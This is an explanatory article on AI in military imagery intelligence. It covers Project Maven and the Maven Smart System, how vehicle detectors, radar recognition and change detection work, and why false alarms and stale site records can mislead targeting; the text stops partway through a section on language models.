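# AI in military imagery intelligence: uses, reliability and the risk of over-reliance

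## What is imagery intelligence, and why did armed forces bring AI into it?

Imagery intelligence is intelligence that analysts draw from satellite, aircraft or drone pictures of the ground. Armed forces use it to count an enemy's tanks, watch a missile site for signs of a launch, choose what to strike and see what a strike destroyed. For most of its history, trained people did this work by looking at photographs. Since 2017, the US military has used computer-vision models for part of this work. These programs learn from examples to locate and label objects in images. Some of the US's NATO allies now use software developed from that effort.

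In American usage, imagery intelligence is part of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which also covers maps, terrain and other data tied to a location. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is in charge of GEOINT and serves both the Pentagon and the civilian intelligence agencies.

### Kinds of imagery

Electro-optical imagery, the ordinary kind, records visible and near-infrared light. A camera can record this light as one broad band, which gives a sharp picture like a black-and-white photograph, or as several bands, which give colour. Some sensors split the light into hundreds of narrow bands. Because certain materials reflect light at very specific frequencies, an analyst can sometimes use these bands to tell a painted camouflage net from real leaves. All these methods need daylight and a clear sky, and none can show what is under a roof.

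Infrared sensors record radiation that surfaces emit or reflect, and display it in shades of grey. A warm engine stands out at night, when an ordinary camera is useless, but an object at the same temperature as the ground around it can fade into the background.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from their echoes, so it works by day or night and in almost any weather. Its images are harder to read than optical ones. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the chief executive of the satellite company Maxar Intelligence explained that radar gives the outlines of objects through cloud, after which an optical satellite can pass over for a clear view. A related radar technique detects moving objects by the shift in frequency of their echoes and plots them as dots, so a truck disappears from the display when it parks.

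Full-motion video, usually from a drone, shows behaviour, such as who gets into a vehicle, where it goes and what happens when it arrives. It often covers a small area, and somebody has to watch it.

An analyst's findings have three levels, whatever the sensor. Detection means establishing that something is there, classification means placing it in a broad category, such as tracked vehicles, and identification means naming the specific type, such as a T-72 tank. An image sharp enough for detection may be far too coarse for identification. Buildings are easy to detect from above, but an analyst mostly has to infer their use (barracks, clinic, warehouse) from vehicles, fences, people and other intelligence.

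### From a picture to a commander's decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound with six trucks in the yard. Someone first had to request that picture. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) ranks such requests. It then works with the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the US government's spy satellites, to direct government and commercial sensors towards the most pressing ones.

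The image then goes to an analyst. NGA has an operations centre that reviews new material, and about a quarter of the agency's workforce works outside its Washington and St. Louis sites, with the commands and agencies it supports. The analyst compares the yard with earlier pictures, counts the trucks, identifies their type if the image allows, and records what the place appears to be for. The earlier pictures are needed because one image cannot show what is normal, and six trucks may be routine at one compound but a cause for alarm at another. Analysts call the normal activity at a place over time its pattern of life.

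The analyst's conclusion goes into a database. In the US, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets the rules for this stage. The database at the time was the Modernized Integrated Database, a catalogue of foreign installations and forces managed by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence agency. Each record includes a site's position and function. Many people later in the chain work from the record and may never open the photograph. If the trucks leave and a furniture workshop moves in, the record stays the same until somebody looks again and amends it.

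In target development, staff at a combatant command, one of the 11 headquarters that run US operations by region or function, turn the record into a proposal. They ask what the compound does for the enemy, because the United States defines a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the ...". NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has a broader definition, to which the United States entered a formal reservation. The staff put their evidence, with its sources, into an electronic target folder. The evidence has to settle questions such as whether a building is an insurgent weapons cache or a general store that only civilians visit, an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The staff must also answer how losing the compound would affect the enemy and how the enemy would react.

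The next step is target vetting, in which intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. They check, for example, that a compound is at the location given in the target folder and still matches its description there. DIA, NGA, the National Security Agency and the CIA are among the agencies that take part. Vetting covers only the intelligence, and a separate step, which the doctrine calls validation, addresses whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. The 2016 manual also sets a time limit for "expedited" vetting, so the Joint Chiefs expected that staff would sometimes have to hurry. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to their warning, in bold type, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

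Planners then match the target with a weapon and estimate the likely harm to civilians, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Afterwards, new imagery shows what the weapon did. If the target is moving, staff have only hours or minutes to work through the same questions. Armed forces first brought AI into this process to help analysts, who had a growing backlog of images.

### More imagery than anyone can view

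Drones made the shortage of analysts severe. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, there were more cameras recording than trained people to watch them, and some aircraft filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told an industry audience in 2017 that analysts stared at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time, doing "the same thing photographic interpreters were doing in World War II", AIwire (2017) reported. Adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to a summary of a Shanahan speech in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

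The best-known measure of the gap comes from Maxar Technologies, which sells satellite imagery to governments. In 2022 its chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites alone. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up with its own satellites. This is a company estimate and CSIS gives no working for it, but it can be roughly checked. *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, a Maxar presentation (Wyand, 2022), put the fleet's capacity at 3.8 million square kilometres a day. To review that area in 85 years, an analyst would have to cover some 120 square kilometres a day, around twice the area of Manhattan, which is a believable pace for someone examining each street and yard.

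It is less clear that anybody needs to look at all of it. Much of what a satellite photographs is sea, desert or farmland, and analysts have always worked from lists of places that matter. The estimate therefore describes how much imagery goes unseen, not how much intelligence is missed. Still, a surprise would come from the unseen part, which is growing. CSIS notes that the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's, and NGA expects the volume of GEOINT data to triple over the next decade.

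Two further complaints, about fatigue and clerical work, had little to do with volume. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who formerly led Project Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, on people watching screens: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." A model should therefore be compared with a tired analyst at the end of a shift, not a perfect one. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, recalled in 2026 that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures seem to be his impression rather than a measurement, but they help to explain why a project about drone video grew into one about combining every sort of data.

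### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

On 26 April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo that set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. It had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its first job was to sort video from surveillance drones, mainly in the campaign against Islamic State. The Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, published that summer, reports that Cukor said the project covered 38 classes of object and hoped it would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work. Government analysts and a contractor had to clean and label the footage before any model could learn from it. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

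The team depended on commercial partners, including Google. Within a year, details of Google's role had spread among its employees and then to the public (C4ISRNet, 2018). Google withdrew in 2018 after staff protests. Palantir, whose main business is combining large sets of data, took its place soon afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner ever since.

The name "Maven" now refers to two things. Project Maven is the government programme, whose products include the computer-vision models that find and label objects. The Maven Smart System is software that Palantir builds and the Pentagon licenses. It puts those labels on a map with data from many other sources, and lets users plan and order strikes from the same screen. Press reports often merge the two. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Standard, describes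 Maven as a platform that analyses battlefield data "and identifies targets". Under the doctrine above, a model produces detections, and a detection should become a target only after people have developed and vetted it.

The distinction also determines who is responsible for what. In 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project. NGA took over the imagery work, including the models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, paid for licences for the Smart System, on which officers saw the models' results, and managed its text functions. This split lasted for some years. Some duties stayed with the under secretary for intelligence. The handover was slow, and *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for the delay. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*,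 NGA dates its takeover to January 2023 and calls its share "NGA Maven".

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Smart System, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026.

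On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that administration and oversight of the Smart System move from NGA to the CDAO, with the Army handling the contracts. He also wanted it to become a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings a separate budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. It also prompts the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which had lagged even though working headquarters already had the system. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said there had been no formalised training because the system was not yet a programme of record, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg's memo left the future of NGA's own Maven less certain. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history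 of the project, took it to mean that nothing there would change, but said this needed checking.

In the same article, a former senior defence official raised a larger doubt, arguing that software through which commanders direct their forces is "fundamentally different" from software that shows them a shared picture. The Smart System began as a way to share a picture and has been moving towards command. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported in September that it has also spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting.

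In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Existing programmes continue under the new name, according to the official announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), but the public can see less of them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only its two most senior officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System.

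According to CSIS, NATO allies also use the Smart System. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand work with NGA through the Allied System for Geospatial Intelligence, which covers GEOINT cooperation in general and is not an AI programme. Krista Auchenbach, a visiting fellow from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, opened CSIS's 2025 discussion *Space and Data Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* by crediting the war in Ukraine with "significant strides in data technology" and in the military use of commercial services.

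## How does a model find a vehicle in a satellite image?

A computer-vision model searches an image for patterns of pixels like those in its labelled training examples. Each result, called a detection, is a box on the image with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. NGA's public descriptions of Maven leave out the design of its models, but open research, mostly on civilian imagery, describes the usual method in detail.

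### Labelled examples

Training begins with people, who draw boxes around objects in images and name them. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Beihang University in Beijing did this for 174,488 overhead images, drawing about 2.56 million boxes. The team calls the result the largest collection of its kind. Annotators first drew a tight box around every object and gave it a broad category, such as aircraft or ship. They then looked at the aircraft, vehicles and ships one by one, large ones first, and named the exact type where the image allowed. A final review of the full images caught duplicates and omissions. By a conservative estimate, the work took more than 10,000 hours.

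An object too blurred to identify kept its broad label. The xView satellite image collection, in which 26 of the 60 categories are kinds of vehicle, follows the same rule. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025) used xView to estimate road traffic, but its model sorted vehicles only into cars, trucks and others. Identifying a specific type of tank would require finer labels.

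Military labels are harder to get, since few people can tell one foreign missile launcher from another and much of the imagery is secret. NGA has planned labelling contracts worth more than $700 million, probably over several years. By comparison, the whole world spent an estimated $800 million on data labelling two years earlier. The agency also wants to turn the observations its analysts already record in a standard format into labels, so that everyday work produces training data. Edwards (2026) reported in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that the two companies teamed up in August 2026 to expand labelling for NGA and defence programmes.

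Besides the difficulty with labels, vehicles are hard to identify because they cover so few pixels. A truck may fill half the frame of an ordinary photograph, but in a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, a nine-metre truck is about 30 pixels long and 8 wide. At 3 m per pixel it is 3 pixels long, and nobody could say what it is. A quarter of the objects in the Beihang collection measure less than 16 pixels across.

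A truck seen from above can point in any direction. If it stands diagonally, about two-thirds of an upright box around it is bare ground or part of the next truck, so some detectors draw rotated boxes. Intelligence agencies also often have relatively few photographs of the objects that interest them most.

### From tiles to boxes

The program that detects vehicles, a neural network, can process only a limited number of pixels at once before the processor runs out of memory. Inputs are commonly about 1,000 pixels on a side. A satellite image of an area 10 km square, at 30 cm per pixel, has more than a billion pixels. Shrinking the image to fit would make trucks too small to detect, so software cuts it into tiles.

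*VehAnchor* (2026), a method that works out the scale of an aerial image from the vehicles in it, uses tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that overlap by a quarter. An image 4,000 pixels square then makes 25 tiles, and the 10 km square would make nearly 2,000. Because the tiles overlap, a truck that one tile cuts in half usually appears whole in the next. However, *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) points out that large objects may not fit inside a small tile.

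The network then processes each tile in layers. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a cab in front of a flatbed. At many positions across the tile, the network predicts a box and a score for each category it was trained on. In training, software compares these predictions with the human labels and adjusts the network's weights, often tens of millions of them, to reduce the error. A standard detector can only assign categories from its training labels, so it will either miss a new kind of launcher or label it as something else.

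One truck usually gets several boxes, from neighbouring positions and from overlapping tiles. To decide which boxes are duplicates, software calculates their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In the most common procedure, non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit (0.45 in *VehAnchor*), and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

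Merging the detections from separate tiles can produce a miscount. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object on the border between two tiles, where one tile yields a box around a fragment and the other a box around the whole object. The boxes' overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is 0.41. This is below the 0.5 limit for merging them, so both are kept and the object is counted twice. Merging can also undercount objects that stand close together. An early setting of the paper's own merging method was too coarse to separate neighbours, and on one version of the test it missed an extra 20 to 25 percent of the objects that overlapped another of the same kind. Either error matters to an analyst who needs to know whether a yard holds five trucks or six.

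Becker and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB also tested whether tiling is worthwhile. On drone photographs of moderate size, it mostly was not. With ordinary merging, tiles did worse than a single pass over the whole image at higher resolution. Tiling did better on DOTA, a collection of aerial images several thousand pixels wide with up to ten thousand objects in each. The processor's memory limited the single pass on these images, and tiles with the team's improved merging scored 4.3 to 5.6 points higher on a 100-point accuracy scale. Satellite images are closer to the DOTA images than to the drone photographs.

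Finally, the software hides every detection whose confidence score falls below a threshold. *VehAnchor* sets the threshold at 0.1. *Group Evidence Matters* (2025) uses 0.30 for detections on the full image and 0.15 for those on tiles, because later checks remove the extra candidates. Analysts can easily overlook the effect of this choice, because a yard looks equally empty on the screen whether the model found nothing or scored a truck just below the threshold.

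### Precision, recall and the threshold

Testers measure a detector by running it on images that people have already labelled. A detection counts as true if its label is right and its box overlaps the human's box enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Small objects are more likely to fail this test. If a box 8 pixels square is 3 pixels off to one side, its IoU is 0.45 and it fails, while the same error on a box 80 pixels square leaves an IoU of 0.93.

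Two measures follow from the count:

Precision = true detections ÷ (true detections + false detections)

Recall = true detections ÷ (true detections + missed objects)

A detector with low precision raises many false alarms, and one with low recall misses many vehicles. Raising the threshold removes the detections with the lowest scores. Most of these are usually false, so precision tends to rise, but some are real vehicles, so recall falls. The same threshold can give very different results on different sets of images. With the threshold at 0.5, Yang and colleagues' detector had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 89.3% on a set of aircraft images. On a set of ship images, precision was 85.1% and recall was 47.4%, so it missed more than half the ships.

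Average precision (AP) puts the whole trade-off into one number. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision (P) against recall (R), and take the area under the curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

mAP is the mean AP over all categories. Papers often multiply it by 100, and write mAP50 if a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. A stricter version averages the results for IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. On this stricter measure, Yang and colleagues' detector scored 80 on large objects and 32 on small ones. AP is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many false alarms to expect at the single confidence threshold an analyst uses.

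A confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such detections are right, and Yang and colleagues caution that scores from different types of detector mean different things. A threshold that worked for one model may work poorly for its replacement.

### Why a good model can be wrong eleven times out of twelve

Suppose an area holds 100,000 objects, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A model finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 999 other objects. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are launchers, is 90 ÷ 1,089, or 8.3%.

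Most of the model's detections are false because launchers are rare, even though both error rates sound respectable and the model sorted 99% of all objects correctly. For every launcher there are 999 other objects, and an error rate of 1% produces about ten false detections among them, compared with an average of 0.9 true detections. If the area held 10,000 launchers instead of 100, the same model would return 9,000 true detections and 900 false ones, a precision of 91%. If the area held none, all 1,000 detections would be false.

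A different threshold changes the mix but does not remove the problem. The figures in the first and last rows here are invented to show the pattern:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 54.5% |

Even at the high setting, where the model misses 40 launchers, nearly half of what it flags is something else.

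The example also shows why a precision figure from a test can mislead. Testers need many launchers to measure performance, so they may assemble 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other objects. The same model would then return 900 true detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. Recall and the rate of false flags carry over from the test to the field if the images are alike, which they often are not. Even when they are, precision can change because it depends on how common the object is.

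Whether a precision of 8.3% is good enough depends on the use. The model is valuable as a search aid, because an analyst can check 1,089 objects instead of 100,000 and still find 90 launchers. Using the same list to choose targets would be disastrous, because the other 999 objects are not launchers. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 81 launchers and 10 other objects would pass both tests, and precision would rise to 89%. But a good decoy may fool both sensors, and then the second adds much less.

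### Radar images

A camera records a tank roughly as the eye would see it, while imaging radar, or SAR, records how strongly each part of the tank returns a radio pulse. Metal corners appear bright, smooth surfaces that deflect the pulse appear dark, and a grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image. The bright spots move if the tank turns or the satellite passes at a different angle. Models trained on photographs therefore work poorly on radar images. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) describes a test of DINOv2, a powerful general vision model, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Given simulated and real radar images of ten types of vehicle, the model grouped them by whether they were simulated or real, not by vehicle type.

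Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) systems often split the work into two stages. A detector looks for clusters of echoes that stand out from the surrounding ground, and a recognition model then identifies the vehicle in a small cut-out of the image. Developers have to supply examples from many angles, so the labels in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of civilian vehicles, cover the scene and the sensor as well as the vehicle.

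Recognition models score about 99% on MSTAR, the standard image set of ten military vehicle types, but the vehicle accounts for only part of that score. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the right vehicle type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this because the ground differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. On the newer ATRNet-STAR images, the figure was 63%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On unfamiliar scenes from that collection, hiding the background improved accuracy, although it stayed low.

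Viewing angle mattered about as much. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle differed by 15° from the nearest one in training, and 26% when it differed by 45°. Shaya then added training examples at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a 45° difference, accuracy on those few fell from 22% to 9%, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen at the test angle. Reference libraries of foreign equipment always have gaps like this, so a radar model can confidently name the wrong vehicle because it has no examples of the right one at that angle.

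### Detecting change

Change detection looks for any difference between two images of the same place, whereas a detector looks for specified types of object. Software first lines the images up so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It then compares the images directly, the features that a network extracts from each, or the lists of objects detected in each, such as six trucks on Tuesday and none on Friday.

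Most differences between two images of the same place are of no interest. Shadows move, fields change colour, snow falls, and a tall building seems to lean another way when the satellite passes on its other side. Developers train networks on pairs of images in which people have marked the changes that matter, so that the network learns to ignore the rest. Radar is unaffected by changes in sunlight and allows a more sensitive comparison. If two passes follow nearly the same path, software can compare the exact timing of the returning waves as well as their strength, which can reveal tyre tracks too faint to see in either image. Vegetation moving in the wind also alters the returning waves, so the technique works best on bare ground.

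NGA illustrates slow change with satellite images of the South China Sea that show artificial reefs being built from pumped sand over 25 months. In July 2026 the agency invited companies to offer AI that would detect changes across the whole globe, in support of its basic map data and digital models of the Earth (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). Such a system could prompt someone to recheck a site whose database record is out of date. It would not identify what the site had become, and it would miss a change in a building's use that did not alter its appearance.

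### Pretraining on unlabelled images

An agency may have millions of pictures of trucks but only a few dozen of a new launcher. Detectors trained with fewer labels tend to be less accurate. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Guidance for Sparsely Annotated Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) reports that one existing method reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 43 with 1% of the labels in DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, and 58 with 10%.

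Pretraining helps when labelled images are scarce. The network first trains on a large archive of unlabelled images. In one common exercise, software hides parts of each image and the network learns to fill them in. In another, the network learns to give matching descriptions to two altered copies of the same image. Both exercises teach it regularities such as the shapes of roofs and the way shadows fall. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a small labelled set for their task. A network pretrained on broad Earth-observation data for reuse in many tasks is called a geospatial foundation model. Google's *Earth AI* (2025) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the network trains on three labelled tasks, including object detection. To find objects from only a few examples, the system adds a small classifier after a general pretrained detector.

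Several results suggest that pretraining on aerial or radar images helps, especially when labels are scarce. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) pretrained detectors on rough labels instead of none. With 50 to 100 hand-labelled images, these detectors performed about as well as models trained on 443. The advantage mostly disappeared once hand labels were plentiful. Inkawhich found the same with radar. DINOv2 with further training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images beat the original DINOv2 by 7.3 percentage points when both were fine-tuned on 10 labelled examples of each vehicle. With 100 or more examples of each, the original was slightly ahead.

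Some tasks need few labels. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), AI agents built the models, and one that used six labelled tiles mapped land cover better than an older network trained on the full set. The models reached only 69 to 73% of their full-label score when given 0.5 to 1.4% of the labels on three other datasets, including one of radar images. Land cover is also easier to learn than weapons because every tile contains many examples.

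Pretraining a network on satellite images does not always work better than pretraining it on ordinary photographs. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has a version trained on each, and *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that the satellite version did worse on a standard set of satellite tasks. Inkawhich saw the same on radar images, and suspects that networks learn about scenes from satellite archives and about objects from web photographs. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, gave 100 pretrained models identical tests. General vision models were competitive on sharp colour images, but geospatial models did better where the sensor records extra bands of light. When mapping floods from such images, for example, a leading geospatial model had an average IoU of 89%, against 76% for DINOv3. None of this directly measures how well a model finds military vehicles.

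Radar datasets have been small. Two leading radar models were trained on 180,000 and 560,000 images, according to *SARMAE* (2025), which introduced the first dataset of a million. In comparison, DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion photographs. More radar images may not stop models from relying on the ground around a vehicle. Shaya tested the model trained on 180,000 images and found that it relied on the background 4 to 6 points more than a network pretrained on photographs, although the two scored almost the same on complete images.

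Published scores are a poor guide to which foundation model is best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same test. In 47 of those cases, the scores differed by five points or more. One model's score for outlining cashew plantations was 30 in one paper and 62 in another, and the papers gave too little detail to explain why. Because 39% of the papers released no model that others could run, a buyer often cannot settle such a disagreement by repeating the test.

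## How does AI put an image in context?

A detector's output describes a single image, such as six boxes labelled "truck" at certain coordinates and a certain time. To judge whether the trucks are making a delivery or preparing for an attack, an analyst needs information from outside the image, such as how many trucks the yard usually holds and who has been using a radio there. Software can link detections over time, match them with other sources, and add them to the record of a known site. These links can expose a wrong detection, but they can also make it look better supported than it is.

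### Tracks and patterns of life

A detector processes each frame of a drone video separately, so a second program, a tracker, has to match each truck in one frame to the same truck in the next. It estimates each truck's speed and direction, predicts its next position, and picks the new detection that best matches that position and the truck's appearance. At 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves about half a metre between frames, so the match is usually easy. If the detector briefly misses the truck, the tracker extends the predicted path until a detection appears near it.

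Trackers usually fail when something blocks the view or similar vehicles crowd together. If two white vans pass under a bridge, the tracker may swap them. If it does, an analyst tracing one of them from a weapons depot will end up at the wrong house. The risk grows over a long journey. A tracker that gets each difficult match right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

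Satellite images of one place may be hours or days apart, by which time a truck could be anywhere, so software follows the place instead. It builds up a pattern of life from repeated counts and flags departures from it. In the simplest version, it calculates the average count μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the count usually varies, and flags a new count x if

|x − μ| ÷ σ > 3

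Software that flags counts more than three standard deviations from a site's average will flag 13 trucks at a yard that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2. It won't flag the same yard when it is empty, though that may matter more. If counts follow a bell curve, a system that checks 10,000 sites a day with this rule will also flag about 27 of them when nothing unusual has happened.

Neural networks can learn patterns that involve many measurements at once. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (Kurtenbach, 2025) used autoencoders, which learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal behaviour reconstructs unusual behaviour badly, so a large error signals an anomaly. The study used data on satellite orbits, not images, but the method also suits vehicle counts or ship movements.

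A flag shows that the pattern changed, but not why. A yard can empty because of a holiday, a flood or an order to move. The pattern also covers only the times when a sensor was collecting. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same local time each day, so a baseline built from their images can miss everything that happens at night.

Construction is easier to follow because it stays in one place. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) used 335 satellite observations from between December 2019 and July 2024 to date new construction at one site. The method first put the images on a common scale, since brightness drifted over time and clouds spoiled some of them. It then estimated the probability of construction at each pixel on each date and searched these estimates for lasting shifts. This gives the date and position of a new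 building, but not its purpose.

In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) want a model to go further and describe what is happening, with answers such as "this completed building is likely a data center". They treat the site as the target and follow it from land clearing to completion. From 21,837 labelled satellite images, they generated 65,511 questions and answers on single images, plus roughly 2.3 million comparisons of two dates. They have not yet reported how well a model trained on them performs.

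### Radar, signals, documents and no-strike lists

Software can match two sources only if both give a place and a time. Satellite images come with fairly exact coordinates, but an intercepted radio signal may not. If the transmitter's position is known only to within 500 m, it could be anywhere in an area of about 0.8 square kilometres, which in a town may hold hundreds of buildings. Documents often give a name instead of coordinates, and one site may have several names and spellings.

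NGA is developing models that combine several types of data, including optical, radar and infrared images and text reports. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, one aim is to keep the analysis going when cloud or darkness degrades a source. This is useful, but when radar replaces a camera under cloud, the analyst has only one source and can't check it against the other, even if the screen looks the same as on a clear day.

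A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Software can instantly compare a proposed target's coordinates with the list. A match is a strong reason to stop, but the lack of one shows only that nobody has listed the place.

### The record of a known site

Linking a detection to a known site can change how likely it is to be correct more than any improvement to the detector. In the launcher example, the same model's precision rose from 8.3% to 91% when launchers made up one in ten objects instead of one in 1,000. If records list a site as a missile base, analysts have reason to expect the higher precision there, and the extra confidence comes entirely from the records.

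If the missile unit leaves but the record isn't updated, that confidence is misplaced. The detector will still flag 1% of the buses and lorries that now use the site, and the outdated record will give analysts reason to believe these false alarms. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been moving its records from the Modernized Integrated Database to a successor called MARS, but The Decoder reports that the transition is late.

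Records matter most for fixed sites. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the US military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, while a fixed military compound would probably come from a target list the United States has compiled over decades. An analyst who looks at a new image of an old compound already has an answer in mind from the record, whereas an analyst studying a moving launcher starts with the image and uses records to help interpret it.

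### How the Maven Smart System joins the steps

The Maven Smart System does all this linking on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to research by Katrina Manson cited by CSIS, and people in the industry told CSIS the number has grown considerably since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult them on separate systems, and sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

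CSIS pieced together the sequence below from public demonstrations and documents.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around an object in the image and labels it | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Selection | Shows the object on a map with data from other sources | Selects it as a target |
| Strike options | Ranks available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares them and chooses one |
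| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assessment | Shows sensor feeds of the result | Judges the effect |

At each stage the software passes on less of the original evidence. The first user sees the image, the next sees an object on a map with a type, position and time, and the person choosing an aircraft may need only the coordinates. An opinion article at Blaze Media describes the underlying database, the Maven Ontology, as a set of objects, properties and links that analysts work on instead of raw feeds. This lets them search thousands of objects at once. But if the first user hurriedly confirms a doubtful label, later users may see only a confirmed label. CSIS's account does not specify whether the confidence score and original image stay attached to the object.

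CSIS's account of the demonstrations also goes from the detected object to the strike options without mentioning target vetting. Vetting can take place outside the software or in another part of it, so the omission does not show that units skip it. But the software does make it easy to move quickly to the next step. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that the company can automate parts of the process so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target on a phone or tablet.

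Putting everything on one map means that a wrong label reaches everyone who looks at that spot, whereas an analyst who had to consult eight systems could find conflicting information in two of them. Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### What language models add

Detectors produce lists that someone has to interpret. A large language model can answer a typed question such as "Which yards near the border have gained trucks since Monday?" by searching the system's data and writing a summary. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He also described them helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action.

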